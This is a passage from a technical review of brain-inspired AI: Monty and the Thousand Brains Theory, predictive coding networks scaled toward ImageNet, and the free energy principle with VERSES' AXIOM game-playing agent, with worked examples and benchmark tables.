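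They also limited Monty to seeing one side of an object, as the networks did, by fixing its viewpoint and switching off its hypothesis-testing policy. These tests used new rotations but no noise. After one training view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of them and the ViT trained from scratch about 30%, against 1.3% for guessing. After eight views Monty reached 88%. The pre-trained ViT learned to recognise objects about as quickly but was much worse at judging rotation. Monty's rotation estimates were still rough at that stage, with a mean error of 46 degrees.

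The gap was wider when the systems had to learn the 77 objects in sequence, without seeing earlier ones again. Monty lost only a little accuracy as similar objects accumulated, while the pre-trained ViT overwrote what it had learned, a well-known weakness of ordinary network training called catastrophic forgetting. Monty avoids this largely by keeping a separate map for each object. Leadholm and colleagues argue that its advantage did not come from a larger memory, since the maps came to only about 4 million parameters. But a network can also use separate storage. An engineer could freeze the pre-trained ViT, save its output for every training image, and label each new image by the closest match. This would also avoid overwriting, but the team did not report trying it.

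Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training Monty took about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than training a ViT from scratch, and 528 million times fewer than training the pre-trained ViT. Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the pre-trained ViT's operations, because it went through 14 million images 90 times, while the final training went through 1,078 images 25 times. Someone who downloads the pre-trained network only has to run the final training, which still takes roughly 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty. Keeping computation low is harder during recognition, because Monty searches every map it has stored, and the number of operations therefore grows in proportion to the number of known objects.

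Using fewer operations also does not guarantee a fast program. In *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*, a user named skj9865 reported that Monty took 3 to 5 seconds to recognise each YCB object and wanted it to be at least ten times faster. Viviane Clay, the project's director, replied that Monty was research code and that the team had not optimised it much for speed.

### What would a fair contest look like?

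Leadholm and colleagues have a good argument against ordinary image benchmarks, in which a system labels complete pictures drawn at random from a fixed collection. An animal or robot, by contrast, sees only part of its surroundings, has to move to see more, and meets the same object many times in a row before meeting the next. Monty can't view a photographed object from another side, so a low score on ImageNet would be weak evidence against the Thousand Brains Theory.

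The YCB test corrects these problems but helps Monty in a different way. An ordinary image classifier receives only coloured pixels. Monty receives the exact position of each point in space and the direction and curvature of the surface, and it can calculate exactly how far the sensor has moved. The ViTs also received depth, but as an extra image channel that was absent from their pre-training. Monty's programmers had written into its code how depth relates to shape and rotation, while the ViTs had to learn this from a few pictures of each object, 14 in the standard set-up.

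A ViT is therefore a reasonable baseline for learning from few examples, but a weak one for finding an object's rotation from depth data. Engineers have built networks specifically for that task, including DenseFusion (2019), which Leadholm and colleagues cited but did not test.

In a fair comparison, Monty, a network designed for three-dimensional data and a conventional robotics program would all receive the same depth readings and sensor positions. Each could choose its own movements, up to the same limit. The continual-learning test would include a frozen network with stored examples. The objects would be real ones on a cluttered table, measured by an imperfect depth camera, and someone outside the teams would choose them in advance. If Monty still outperformed the others by a clear margin, the benchmark explanation would have strong support. Existing results show it can do well on a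 task suited to its design, which is more than HTM's anomaly benchmark established.

Handwritten characters are a useful check because learning from few examples is one of Monty's supposed strengths. Researchers often test this ability with the Omniglot dataset, which contains characters from many alphabets drawn by different people. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset*, a page in the software's documentation, says that Monty's ability to generalise there "is not great". It attributes this to Monty storing each letter as one rigid whole, although the shape of a letter varies widely. The YCB experiments did not reveal this weakness because they used the same mug in training and testing. Recognising a mug of a different shape would be closer to recognising a letter in someone else's handwriting.

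An undergraduate researcher reported a more surprising failure in the forum post *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*. Monty identified upright characters correctly but misclassified every rotated one, even though handling rotation is central to its design. The cause may have been a mistake in the set-up, or the flatness of the images, which lack the curved surfaces that help Monty calculate rotations. Either way, the YCB results on rotation do not necessarily hold for other kinds of data.

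### Cortex or robotics?

Leadholm and colleagues state that their results do not focus on biological realism in the implementation. Monty contains no simulated neurons, synapses or grid cells. It stores its maps as lists of coordinates, rotates them with matrices and finds nearby points with a k-d tree, a standard search structure. Its success is therefore evidence that a system can recognise objects by moving a sensor over them and keeping a map, but is only weak evidence about whether cortical columns work this way.

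Monty's method is much like particle-filter localization, which robotics researchers already had. A robot with a map of a building starts with many guesses about where it is. When the robot moves, the program moves every guess by the same amount, compares the sensor readings with what the map shows at each guessed location, and favours the guesses that fit. Monty does the same with a mug in place of the building, but its guesses also cover which mug it is and how the mug is rotated.

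Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the connection, citing a 2011 system that treated recognition by touch as localization and a 2014 humanoid robot that used a particle filter to recognise objects in its hand. Earlier researchers had also used the idea of moving to wherever the leading guesses differ most, including for navigation on the ocean floor.

Monty does differ from the 2014 robot, which compared large flat views of an object. Monty tracks a point in three dimensions and combines tiny patches. The earlier system also had no way to add further sensors, and its developers did not measure how accurately it judged rotation. The cortical theory plausibly led Monty's designers to use small patches, many interchangeable modules and one message format for every sense. However, Leadholm and colleagues attribute Monty's ability to handle complex objects to "a variety of technical developments",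 including ways to track thousands of hypotheses and to transform observations by the inferred rotation. The theory calls for a map and movement, but most of the working detail came from geometry and engineering, which is close to what the underspecification explanation predicts.

A dispute over the order of sensations also shows how much the theory leaves open. Bose (2026), in *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, argues that Monty neglects sequence, which Hawkins had treated as fundamental to the brain's memory. In Bose's example, a finger passes over a smooth surface, a curve and an edge, with these measurements:

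smooth (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) + curve (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) + edge (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) = (1.2, 1.2, 1.2)

Adding up features gives the same total forwards and in reverse, so a program that does only that cannot tell the two directions apart. Bose would replace the measurements with bursts of simulated nerve signals whose order carries the information. On artificial objects with the same features in different arrangements, this method scored 100% and simple addition scored 51.2%, no better than chance.

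The criticism is weaker than it looks from those numbers, because Monty checks each feature against a location on a map rather than simply adding features up. It can therefore distinguish two objects with the same parts in different places. Bose acknowledges that Monty tracks displacement, and left a test on the YCB objects for later. Recognizing a mug as the same object whichever way a finger moves across it is also useful. Even so, Bose's design and Monty would have few central mechanisms in common, though both would count as implementations of the Thousand Brains Theory.

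### Funding and progress in 2026

The project has had little money by the standards of AI research. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024 to develop an AI platform for global health and other uses in poorer countries. According to Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, Hawkins said the foundation approached Numenta because it was interested in the theory. In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent non-profit with seven full-time staff, led by Clay, with Hawkins as an adviser and board member. A lack of resources is therefore hard to dismiss as an explanation for Monty's limits, although more staff alone would not fix a design whose search grows with every object it learns.

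The team's answer to both the search problem and the trouble with handwriting is composition, or storing an object as an arrangement of parts that other objects can share. A letter would become a set of strokes, and a mug with a logo would reuse the models of the mug and the logo. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/09* (2025), a recorded research meeting, covered possible tests of this ability, including Omniglot and a dataset the team would generate itself. The team's own dataset would need strong outside baselines to avoid the problem Numenta had with its anomaly benchmark.

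Other central abilities were at an early stage. The 2025 experiments did not cover objects that move or change, or actions that alter the world. They also relied on labels, although the designers intend Monty to learn mainly without them. In *How could Monty speak?*, a forum discussion, a project member described the existing version of label-free learning as "very basic" because the team had prioritised composition and object behaviour.

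The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a quarterly review, reported progress on composition, a working prototype that connects Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and a completed code repository for ultrasound. Medical ultrasound would be a much better test than another set of simulated objects. The operator sees only a thin slice of the body at a time and has to move the probe to understand the body's shape, so the task requires the combination of sensing and movement that the theory depends on. Researchers could also give the same scans and probe positions to a conventional network for comparison.

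## Predictive coding networks: from a model of vision to ImageNet

Hierarchical temporal memory and Monty both avoid the need to pass an error back through many layers. Predictive coding, an older theory of the cortex, addresses that problem directly, and researchers have taken networks based on it much further on standard benchmarks than either of the other two.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version of predictive coding in 1999, as a model of the visual cortex. In their model, each higher area predicts the activity of the area below it. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its activity and sends up only the difference, the prediction error. The higher area then adjusts its activity until its predictions fit better. The connections also change, more slowly, so that similar images produce smaller errors in future.

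Rao and Ballard used the model to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but much less to a longer one. Natural scenes contain many long edges, so a higher area that receives input from more of the image can predict the middle of a long bar from its surroundings. A short bar doesn't match the prediction, so an error remains. After training on photographs of natural scenes, the error cells in their small network behaved the same way. Karl Friston later absorbed predictive coding into the free energy principle, a much broader theory of the brain.

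Predictive coding attracted AI researchers because each connection learns using only the activity and error next to it. That might solve credit assignment without the information from distant layers that backpropagation needs.

### Settling first, learning second

A modern predictive coding network is a stack of layers. The first layer holds the input, and during training the last layer holds the correct answer. The layers between them are free to change. The network tries to reduce a quantity called its energy, which is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors:

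E = ½ Σ‖h_k − f_k(θ_k, h_{k−1})‖²

Here h_k is the activity of layer k, θ_k stands for the weights (connection strengths) leading into it, and f_k(θ_k, h_{k−1}) is the activity that the previous layer predicts for it.

Training on an example takes two steps. In the first, the weights stay fixed while the activities settle. The activities in each middle layer move both toward the prediction the layer receives and toward values that better predict the next layer. In the second step, the activities stay fixed and each weight changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its input and the error at its output.

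The smallest useful example is a chain of three cells, with an input of 1, two weights of 1 and a target of 2. An ordinary forward pass gives the hidden cell a value of 1 and the output a value of 1, which is too low by 1. Predictive coding fixes the output at 2 and lets the hidden value h move. The energy is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(2 − h)²

At h = 1 the energy is 0.5, all of it from the output error. Raising h creates an error at the hidden cell but reduces the one at the output. The energy reaches its minimum of 0.25 at h = 1.5, where each error is 0.5. The first weight then increases by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 times the learning rate, and the second by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the learning rate.

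Backpropagation leaves the hidden value at 1 and uses the full output error of 1, so both weights increase by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update brings the network's output to 1.21, compared with about 1.13 under predictive coding. A higher learning rate would not make the two methods equivalent, because predictive coding changes the weights in a ratio of 2 to 3 and backpropagation changes them equally.

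That difference could be an advantage. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) explain in *ePC* that the network first finds the activity that learning should produce, and only then changes the weights. They cite experiments in which this order reduced interference between training examples and helped networks learn continuously. Supporters claimed the same strengths for HTM and Monty.

### The attempt to turn it into backpropagation

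From 2017 to 2022, however, much of the theoretical work aimed to eliminate the difference between predictive coding and backpropagation. If a network with local learning rules could reproduce backpropagation, the brain might be using the method that already worked in AI.

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a predictive coding network approximates backpropagation if the strength of the prediction errors decreases exponentially with depth. In 2020, Yuhang Song and colleagues found that the two methods match at the very start of settling. In the chain above, a first settling step of size 1 moves the hidden value from 1 to 2. This leaves a hidden error of 1, the same error that backpropagation would compute. But the second weight has to change before the hidden value moves, and in a deeper network each layer would have to learn just when the error first reached it.

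In 2022, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley extended the correspondence with backpropagation to almost any network design by fixing every prediction at its value from the forward pass. In the chain, both predictions would stay at 1 even as the hidden cell's value changed, so the output error would stay at 1 and the hidden error would settle at 1. If the network also used the hidden cell's original value to update the second weight, both weight updates would equal backpropagation's.

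Later analysis traced these results to a common cause. When the activities move only slightly from their forward-pass values, the resulting errors are proportional to those backpropagation computes. In the chain, for example, a settling step of 0.1 leaves a hidden error of 0.1, one tenth of the error backpropagation computes.

By 2023, one of the main contributors to this work had come to see it as largely a dead end. The assumptions that made predictive coding match backpropagation also removed most of its biological appeal. A brain would need precise timing for each layer, or a way to store its original predictions while its activity changed. The matching version was a slower form of backpropagation with many of the same problems, and the field had learned almost nothing from it about how the brain assigns credit. It was more promising to study predictive coding where it differs from backpropagation,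 for example in learning from a few examples at a time or filling in missing inputs.

This criticism is persuasive as a verdict on the engineering. A method that exactly copies backpropagation's updates cannot learn anything better, and on ordinary computers it needs extra steps to do so. As a verdict on the neuroscience, it now needs qualifying, because Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, found a route to backpropagation that needs neither frozen predictions nor special timing. For networks without nonlinear steps, they used the following relationship:

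energy after settling = ordinary squared error ÷ s

With one hidden layer, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In the chain, s = 1 + 1² = 2, which is why the energy settled at 0.25 rather than 0.5. Predictive coding can reduce its energy by increasing s as well as by correcting the output. Increasing s requires a larger second weight, which accounts for the extra 0.25 that made the second update differ from the first.

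The effect shrinks in wide networks. If the program scales the weights so that training stays stable as layers get wider, s is roughly 1 + 1/N for a single hidden layer of N cells. With 1,000 cells, s is about 1.001, and the updates nearly match backpropagation's. In deeper networks with shortcut connections, the relative difference is proportional to depth divided by width. Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including small transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

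They suggest that the brain could implement backpropagation in this way, since a neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses and the cortex has only six layers. The comparison is loose, because the six anatomical layers are not six successive stages of processing, and visual signals pass through several cortical areas. The network must also settle fully, and their deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps for each update. They therefore trained these models for only 100 updates and did not show that they could reach competitive accuracy. They also point out that predictive coding had been shown to learn faster than backpropagation only under conditions that become unstable as networks grow. Other stable designs may exist, but the ones they identified work like backpropagation.

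### Why deeper networks failed

Until recently, most papers on predictive coding used their own small tasks and rarely compared their methods with one another. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provided shared software and a common set of tests, including CIFAR-10, with 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 slightly larger photographs in 200 categories. The table shows the accuracy of the best of six predictive coding variants and the better of two backpropagation baselines. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, while ResNet-18 has 18 layers with shortcuts between them.

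| Network | CIFAR-10: predictive coding | CIFAR-10: backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet: predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet: backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| VGG-7 | 88.4% | 89.9% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| VGG-9 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 41.6% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 93.2% | 16.0% | 58.0% |

In five-layer networks, predictive coding matched backpropagation or did slightly better, although the comparison favours predictive coding by using the best of its six variants. With 18 layers, it fell far behind. Predictive coding got its best results from the shallowest network, while backpropagation got its best from the deepest. This is a serious problem for a method meant to explain learning in a deep hierarchy.

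Goemaere and colleagues traced one cause to the way computers simulate settling. The simulation starts with a forward pass, after which only the output has an error. Each settling step then adjusts the activities by a fraction of the error signal, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With a fraction of 0.1, the last hidden layer receives a tenth of the signal, the layer before it a hundredth, and the one before that a thousandth. After four to eight layers, the signal drops below the precision of standard computer arithmetic. With more steps it eventually gets to the early layers, but in a 20-layer test network it took nearly 100 steps to reach the bottom. If the program stops sooner, the early layers learn almost nothing.

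Pinchetti and colleagues found that a larger step of 1 spread the energy much more evenly between layers, but it also lowered accuracy.

*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) combined three fixes. When the error first reaches a layer, the program amplifies it to offset the weakening caused by the small step size. The program calculates weight changes by comparing the settled activity with the prediction from the original forward pass. Finally, it stops a standard normalisation component from updating its running statistics during settling. Together, these changes raised a 15-layer network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 23.0% to 53.0%, compared with 53.2% for backpropagation.

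No single repair was enough. With the normalisation change in place, amplification alone gave 18.0% and the stored predictions alone gave 28.6%. Amplification has a basis in the cortical theory, which holds that the brain weights errors by their reliability, or precision. But Qi and colleagues set its timing by hand to compensate for a problem in the simulation. They also acknowledge that storing the original predictions makes the method less biologically plausible.

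Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, adapted a way of scaling activity that other researchers had developed for backpropagation. This made it possible to train networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. *Error Highways* (2026) instead adds feedback connections that skip layers, giving the errors a shorter route.

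Goemaere and colleagues made the most radical change. Their program adjusts the errors directly and calculates the activities from them. The settled state is mathematically the same, but every error affects the output through the whole network. The program can therefore use the calculus behind backpropagation to send a full-strength signal to every layer at once. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.4% for backpropagation and 53.7% for standard predictive coding in the earlier benchmark. In the 20-layer test, the network settled more than 100 times faster.

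Goemaere and colleagues say the method is still predictive coding, because only the settled state determines the weight changes, however the program finds that state. That is a fair description of the mathematics, and the method is useful for simulating hardware that would settle by itself. But it is much weaker as evidence for a local alternative to backpropagation. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes every settling step as containing a backpropagation pass. Goemaere and colleagues also found that their tuning consistently favoured settings close to ordinary backpropagation.

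### Full ImageNet, at twelve times the training time

In June 2026, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier) reported the first predictive coding network trained on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has about 12 times as many pixels as one in Tiny ImageNet.

Their 10-layer network used equilibrium propagation, a training method that Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017. The program nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, rather than fixing it there, and lets the network settle. In the most accurate version, it then restarts from the forward pass, nudges the output slightly away from the answer, and lets the network settle again. The difference between the two settled states determines how the weights change. A version that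 needs less computation nudges the output in only one direction, chosen at random for each example.

| Training method | Top-5 error | Top-1 error | Time on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation, both nudges | 13.23% | 33.81% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, one random nudge | 14.02% | 34.73% | 10 days |
| Backpropagation | 12.20% | 32.35% | 36 hours |

The most accurate version came within about one percentage point of backpropagation on top-5 error, which is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Top-1 error counts only the first guess. Such close scores are expected in theory, because equilibrium propagation's updates approach backpropagation's as the nudge gets smaller. Kerjan and colleagues showed that the approximation still works with realistic nudges, only ten rounds of settling per nudge, and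 a large dataset.

Their smaller experiments suggest that how the answer was presented mattered a great deal. On a small dataset with 100 categories, shifting the output values directly, which is closer to traditional predictive coding, worked about as well as nudging. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, it did significantly worse than nudging with the best choice of error measure. The network that scaled also did not always settle as the original account describes. Its total energy often rose during settling, because the procedure searches for a balance point, which need not be a minimum.

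The backpropagation baseline is very weak by current standards. Kerjan and colleagues compare their result with AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in computer vision in 2012 with a top-5 error of 15.3%. By 2015, a group of residual networks had reached 3.57%. In 2022, Google's CoCa model, which had trained on billions of additional images, got 91% of ImageNet labels right on its first guess, compared with about 66% for the predictive coding network and about 68% for its backpropagation baseline.

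Most of that gap comes from newer designs, larger models and more data, so it is weak evidence about the training rule. The comparison with the identical 10-layer network is much better evidence. Predictive coding was less accurate and took 12 times as long to train, so it does not meet the standard for a working AI system. The faster version still took almost seven times as long and made slightly more errors.

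Better software could shorten training. Kerjan and colleagues did not compile their program into optimised code, a step that made some of Pinchetti and colleagues' predictive coding programs up to 50 times faster. But even when compiled, the seven-layer network in the earlier benchmark took 54.6 seconds per pass through Tiny ImageNet with predictive coding, compared with 7.6 seconds with backpropagation.

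The deeper problem is that predictive coding is poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI. GPUs are fastest when they can do a lot of arithmetic at once. Settling takes many rounds, each of which has to wait for the previous one, and an error needs more rounds to cross a deeper network. In a 2025 thesis, Innocenti estimated that settling would take about 100 times as much computation as the equivalent backpropagation in networks of more than 100 layers, and concluded that predictive coding offers no practical benefit at large scale on GPUs.

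Analogue hardware might change that. A set of connected springs settles into its resting position without step-by-step calculation, and an electrical circuit could in principle do the same. Goemaere and colleagues therefore argue that predictive coding has suffered from the dominance of digital chips. This is a more specific version of the resources explanation, because it calls for a different kind of machine rather than a larger budget. It is plausible, but no suitable hardware exists for training these networks. Kerjan and colleagues also say it is unclear whether anyone could build their network's energy function into a circuit efficiently. A convincing test would be a chip that trained a network to the same accuracy as a GPU while using much less electricity.

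### The cortical theory, or only its training rule?

The networks in these image-classification tests reverse the direction of prediction in Rao and Ballard's model. In that model, higher areas predict lower ones, and errors travel up from the image. In the ImageNet network, the layer nearest the image predicts the next layer, and so on up to the label, so "prediction" means the ordinary forward computation of an image classifier. The errors start at the label and travel back towards the image, as they do in backpropagation.

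After training, the network resembles the cortical theory even less. When it classifies a new photograph, nothing fixes its output, so every layer can match the prediction it receives. All the errors are then zero, and the energy is at its minimum. As both Pinchetti and colleagues and Kerjan and colleagues point out, a single forward pass finds this state. The trained network therefore recognises images without the settling, prediction errors or feedback that the cortex uses to perceive in Rao and Ballard's theory. Rao and Ballard's model also learned from images alone, whereas the ImageNet network needed a human-supplied label for every training photograph.

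The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that a rule derived from predictive coding can train a moderately deep network. Because the experiment did not use top-down prediction of the input, it provides almost no evidence about whether the cortex recognises objects that way, and a failure would have provided equally little.

Researchers have tested versions closer to the original, but on a much smaller scale. Pinchetti and colleagues also trained networks to generate images. They fixed the layer at one end to a picture and let the layer at the other end settle into a compressed description of it. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the best predictive coding variant had a reconstruction error of 0.0013, compared with 0.0033 for a similar network trained by backpropagation. On handwritten digits, the two had nearly equal errors. In another test, networks memorised up to 250 pictures.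 When the researchers hid the bottom half of each picture, the networks restored it with no visible difference from the original.

These tests make better use of what is distinctive about predictive coding. A network that settles can hold fixed whatever information is available and fill in the rest, while an ordinary classifier only maps images to labels. But the network then has to settle every time someone uses it, so the extra computation no longer ends with training. Networks trained with backpropagation can also fill in missing parts of images, so this ability alone would not show that predictive coding has an advantage.

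To test the cortical theory at ImageNet scale, researchers would train a network with top-down predictions on unlabelled images or video, and let its activity settle when it recognises partly hidden objects. They would compare it with a network trained by backpropagation, on the same material and with the same amount of computation, to predict missing parts of its input. Switching off the top-down predictions after training would show whether they helped with recognition.

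## The free energy principle and active inference: a theory broad enough to fit any result?

Predictive coding has equations that a programmer can implement and an experiment can contradict. The larger theory that Karl Friston built around it, the free energy principle, is much harder to implement or test. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in the 2000s, and *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes it as arguably the most ambitious theory of the brain available. According to the principle, the brain seeks to minimise surprise. Supporters treat predictive coding, Bayesian inference and the control of movement as special cases of it. Friston has since extended it to anything that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, including a single cell.

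The company VERSES employed Friston as its chief scientist and set out to build AI on these ideas. Its best-known result, published in 2025, was AXIOM, a game-playing program.

### What free energy measures

The theory assumes that the brain has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the hidden states of the world and to the observations each state would produce. Variational free energy scores a belief against that model:

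F = KL[q(s)‖p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state. The brain's current belief about the state is q(s), and p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o), and is zero when they match. The last term is the surprise, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model.

Suppose someone indoors hears tapping on the window and wonders whether it is raining. Their model gives rain a prior probability of 0.5, and gives tapping a probability of 0.8 if it is raining and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of tapping is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Bayes' rule puts the probability of rain, given the tapping, at 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A listener whose belief in rain is 0.8 has a divergence of zero and a free energy of about 0.69.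 Free energy is higher for a listener who stays at 0.5 (about 0.92) and for an overconfident one at 0.99 (about 0.87).

In a model with millions of possible states, nobody can calculate the Bayesian answer directly. But a program can calculate F from the current belief and the generative model alone, so it can reduce F step by step without knowing the Bayesian answer. This method, called variational inference, is standard in statistics and machine learning and doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a 2003 paper linked the method to the cortex by showing that minimising free energy in this way produces the error signals of predictive coding.

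### Choosing actions

No change of belief can bring the listener's free energy below 0.69. To lower it further, the listener has to act to change what they observe, for example by moving to a quieter room. Active inference is Friston's account of how an agent chooses what to do. The agent imagines the results of several plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Expected free energy is lower for plans that should lead to outcomes the agent prefers or teach it something about the world.

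AXIOM uses a simple version of this, in which preferred outcomes are just points in a game:

score of a plan = expected reward + 0.1 × expected information gain

The best plan has the highest score, which means the lowest expected free energy. Suppose a player can stand still, with an expected reward of 0 and nothing to learn, or try to cross a busy road, with an expected reward of −0.1 and an information gain of 2. Crossing scores −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the player tries it. After several attempts the player has less to learn, and the information gain might fall to 0.5. Crossing then scores −0.05, so the player stays put unless it has found a way to earn points by crossing. The player therefore explores less as its model improves, without a programmer having to schedule the change.

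### Could an experiment refute it?

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticized Bayesian theories of the mind and brain in general. They argued that a modeller who can choose the prior probabilities, the likelihoods and the penalties for different mistakes after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

In the rain example, changing the prior is enough to make the model fit a different result. If volunteers hear the tapping and report an 80% chance of rain, the model above fits them perfectly. If they report 50%, a modeller can suppose that they live somewhere dry and so started with a 20% chance of rain. The two explanations of the tapping are then equally likely, because 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2 are both 0.16, and the correct belief is exactly 0.5. Both groups minimise free energy, and the principle doesn't specify which prior is right. An experimenter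 could still test the model by fixing the prior in advance, perhaps from local rainfall records, but a failure would count against that model only.

The same thing happens with action. Critics objected that a creature that avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston and colleagues replied in 2012 that animals expect to eat and explore, so for them a lifetime in a dark room would be very surprising. The answer is consistent, but it relies on the animal's expectations, and a theorist could explain an animal that stays by choosing different ones.

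Friston accepts that the principle cannot be refuted. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and colleagues compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which doesn't by itself explain how to throw a ball but lets a physicist simulate a particular throw. On their account, a theory becomes falsifiable when someone commits to a specific generative model. Friston's supporters call such theories process theories. The main examples are predictive coding and active inference.

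*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that the principle can't be tested but finds the comparison with the principle of least action too generous, because least action makes a claim about physical systems that could turn out to be false. Noether's theorem is a closer match. It connects each symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity such as energy, but doesn't specify which symmetries the world has. Similarly, the free energy principle connects two mathematical descriptions of a system, provided the system has a certain kind of boundary and has settled into a steady pattern.

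The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is mathematics with no empirical content of its own, and that its supporters and critics had both mistaken it for a description of real organisms. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, replied that careful use of the principle avoids this confusion, because the principle is a way of modelling systems that themselves model their surroundings. This reply may clear the principle of inconsistency, but someone who wants to build a brain still has to find out what the brain's model contains.

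The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker against the process theories. One of the main contributors to research on predictive coding considers the charge almost entirely wrong for that theory, and points out that predictive coding follows from ordinary Bayesian reasoning whether or not the free energy principle is true. This is a good defence of predictive coding, but it also means that the theory's successes aren't evidence for the principle. Predictive coding is still awkward to test, because several different wirings can carry out nearly the same computation. The simplest version can even be rewritten without explicit error signals, so an experiment that found no error cells would rule out only one wiring. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* notes recent attempts to distinguish the predictions of active inference from those of rival theories of cognition, along with the complaint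 that the predictions are too similar to tell apart.

For an engineer, the principle's failure to specify a generative model matters more than the philosophy. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) works through one widely used implementation, partly to show the assumptions it depends on. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a thesis by a researcher who worked on these methods, describes the choice of generative model as "ultimately arbitrary" and says it lies below the level at which the principle operates. The principle is therefore flexible and underspecified, and AXIOM shows how much a builder has to invent.

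### How AXIOM learns a game

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, acknowledged that earlier active inference programs had mostly handled small tasks, with a model hand-crafted for each. They wanted one model that could learn many games from the pixels on the screen. It has four parts, each of which sorts its input into clusters:

- The slot model divides the pixels among up to 32 objects. It describes each object with ten numbers, which cover its position, velocity, colour, size and how long it has been out of sight.
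- The identity model groups objects of similar colour and size into types, so that what the program learns about one red car applies to other red cars.
- The transition model keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, which all objects share.
- The recurrent model learns when each motion occurs and when the player scores. It considers an object's type, position and speed, the nearest other object, and the player's latest action.

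All four parts grow in the same way. When new data arrive, the program adds a cluster if no existing one explains them well enough. Every 500 frames, it also looks for clusters in the recurrent model that it can merge. For example, if a ball has slipped past the paddle at several points along the bottom of the screen, the program starts with a separate cluster for each miss. Merging them produces the general rule that the player loses a point when the ball reaches the bottom edge, including at places where no miss has yet occurred in the program's data.

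To choose a move, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and scores them with the formula above. It makes the first move of the best sequence and then plans again.

The program contains no neural network and doesn't use backpropagation. Each observation updates the clusters that best explain it, so the program largely avoids credit assignment, much as Monty does by storing each object in its own map. This is possible because the designers had already chosen the intermediate steps between pixels and points, which a deep network has to learn.

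### Ten games made for the purpose

VERSES tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple arcade games that its researchers created with help from a large language model. Bounce resembles Pong, Impact resembles Breakout, and in Cross the player must get across eight lanes of traffic. Every object is a single-coloured shape. Players gain a point for each success and lose one for each failure, and they have only 10,000 steps to learn and play.

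The two baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF. DreamerV3, which Google DeepMind helped to develop, learns a neural network model of its surroundings and, as Scientific American explains, uses it to simulate future scenarios before acting. BBF is a neural network that learns which moves lead to reward without building such a model. The table gives the average total score over ten runs of each game. The last two columns are ablations, in which the researchers removed either the use of information gain in planning or the merging of clusters.

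| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 48 |
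| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 | −43 | −45 |
| Sum | 712 | 21 | 15 | 849 | 371 |

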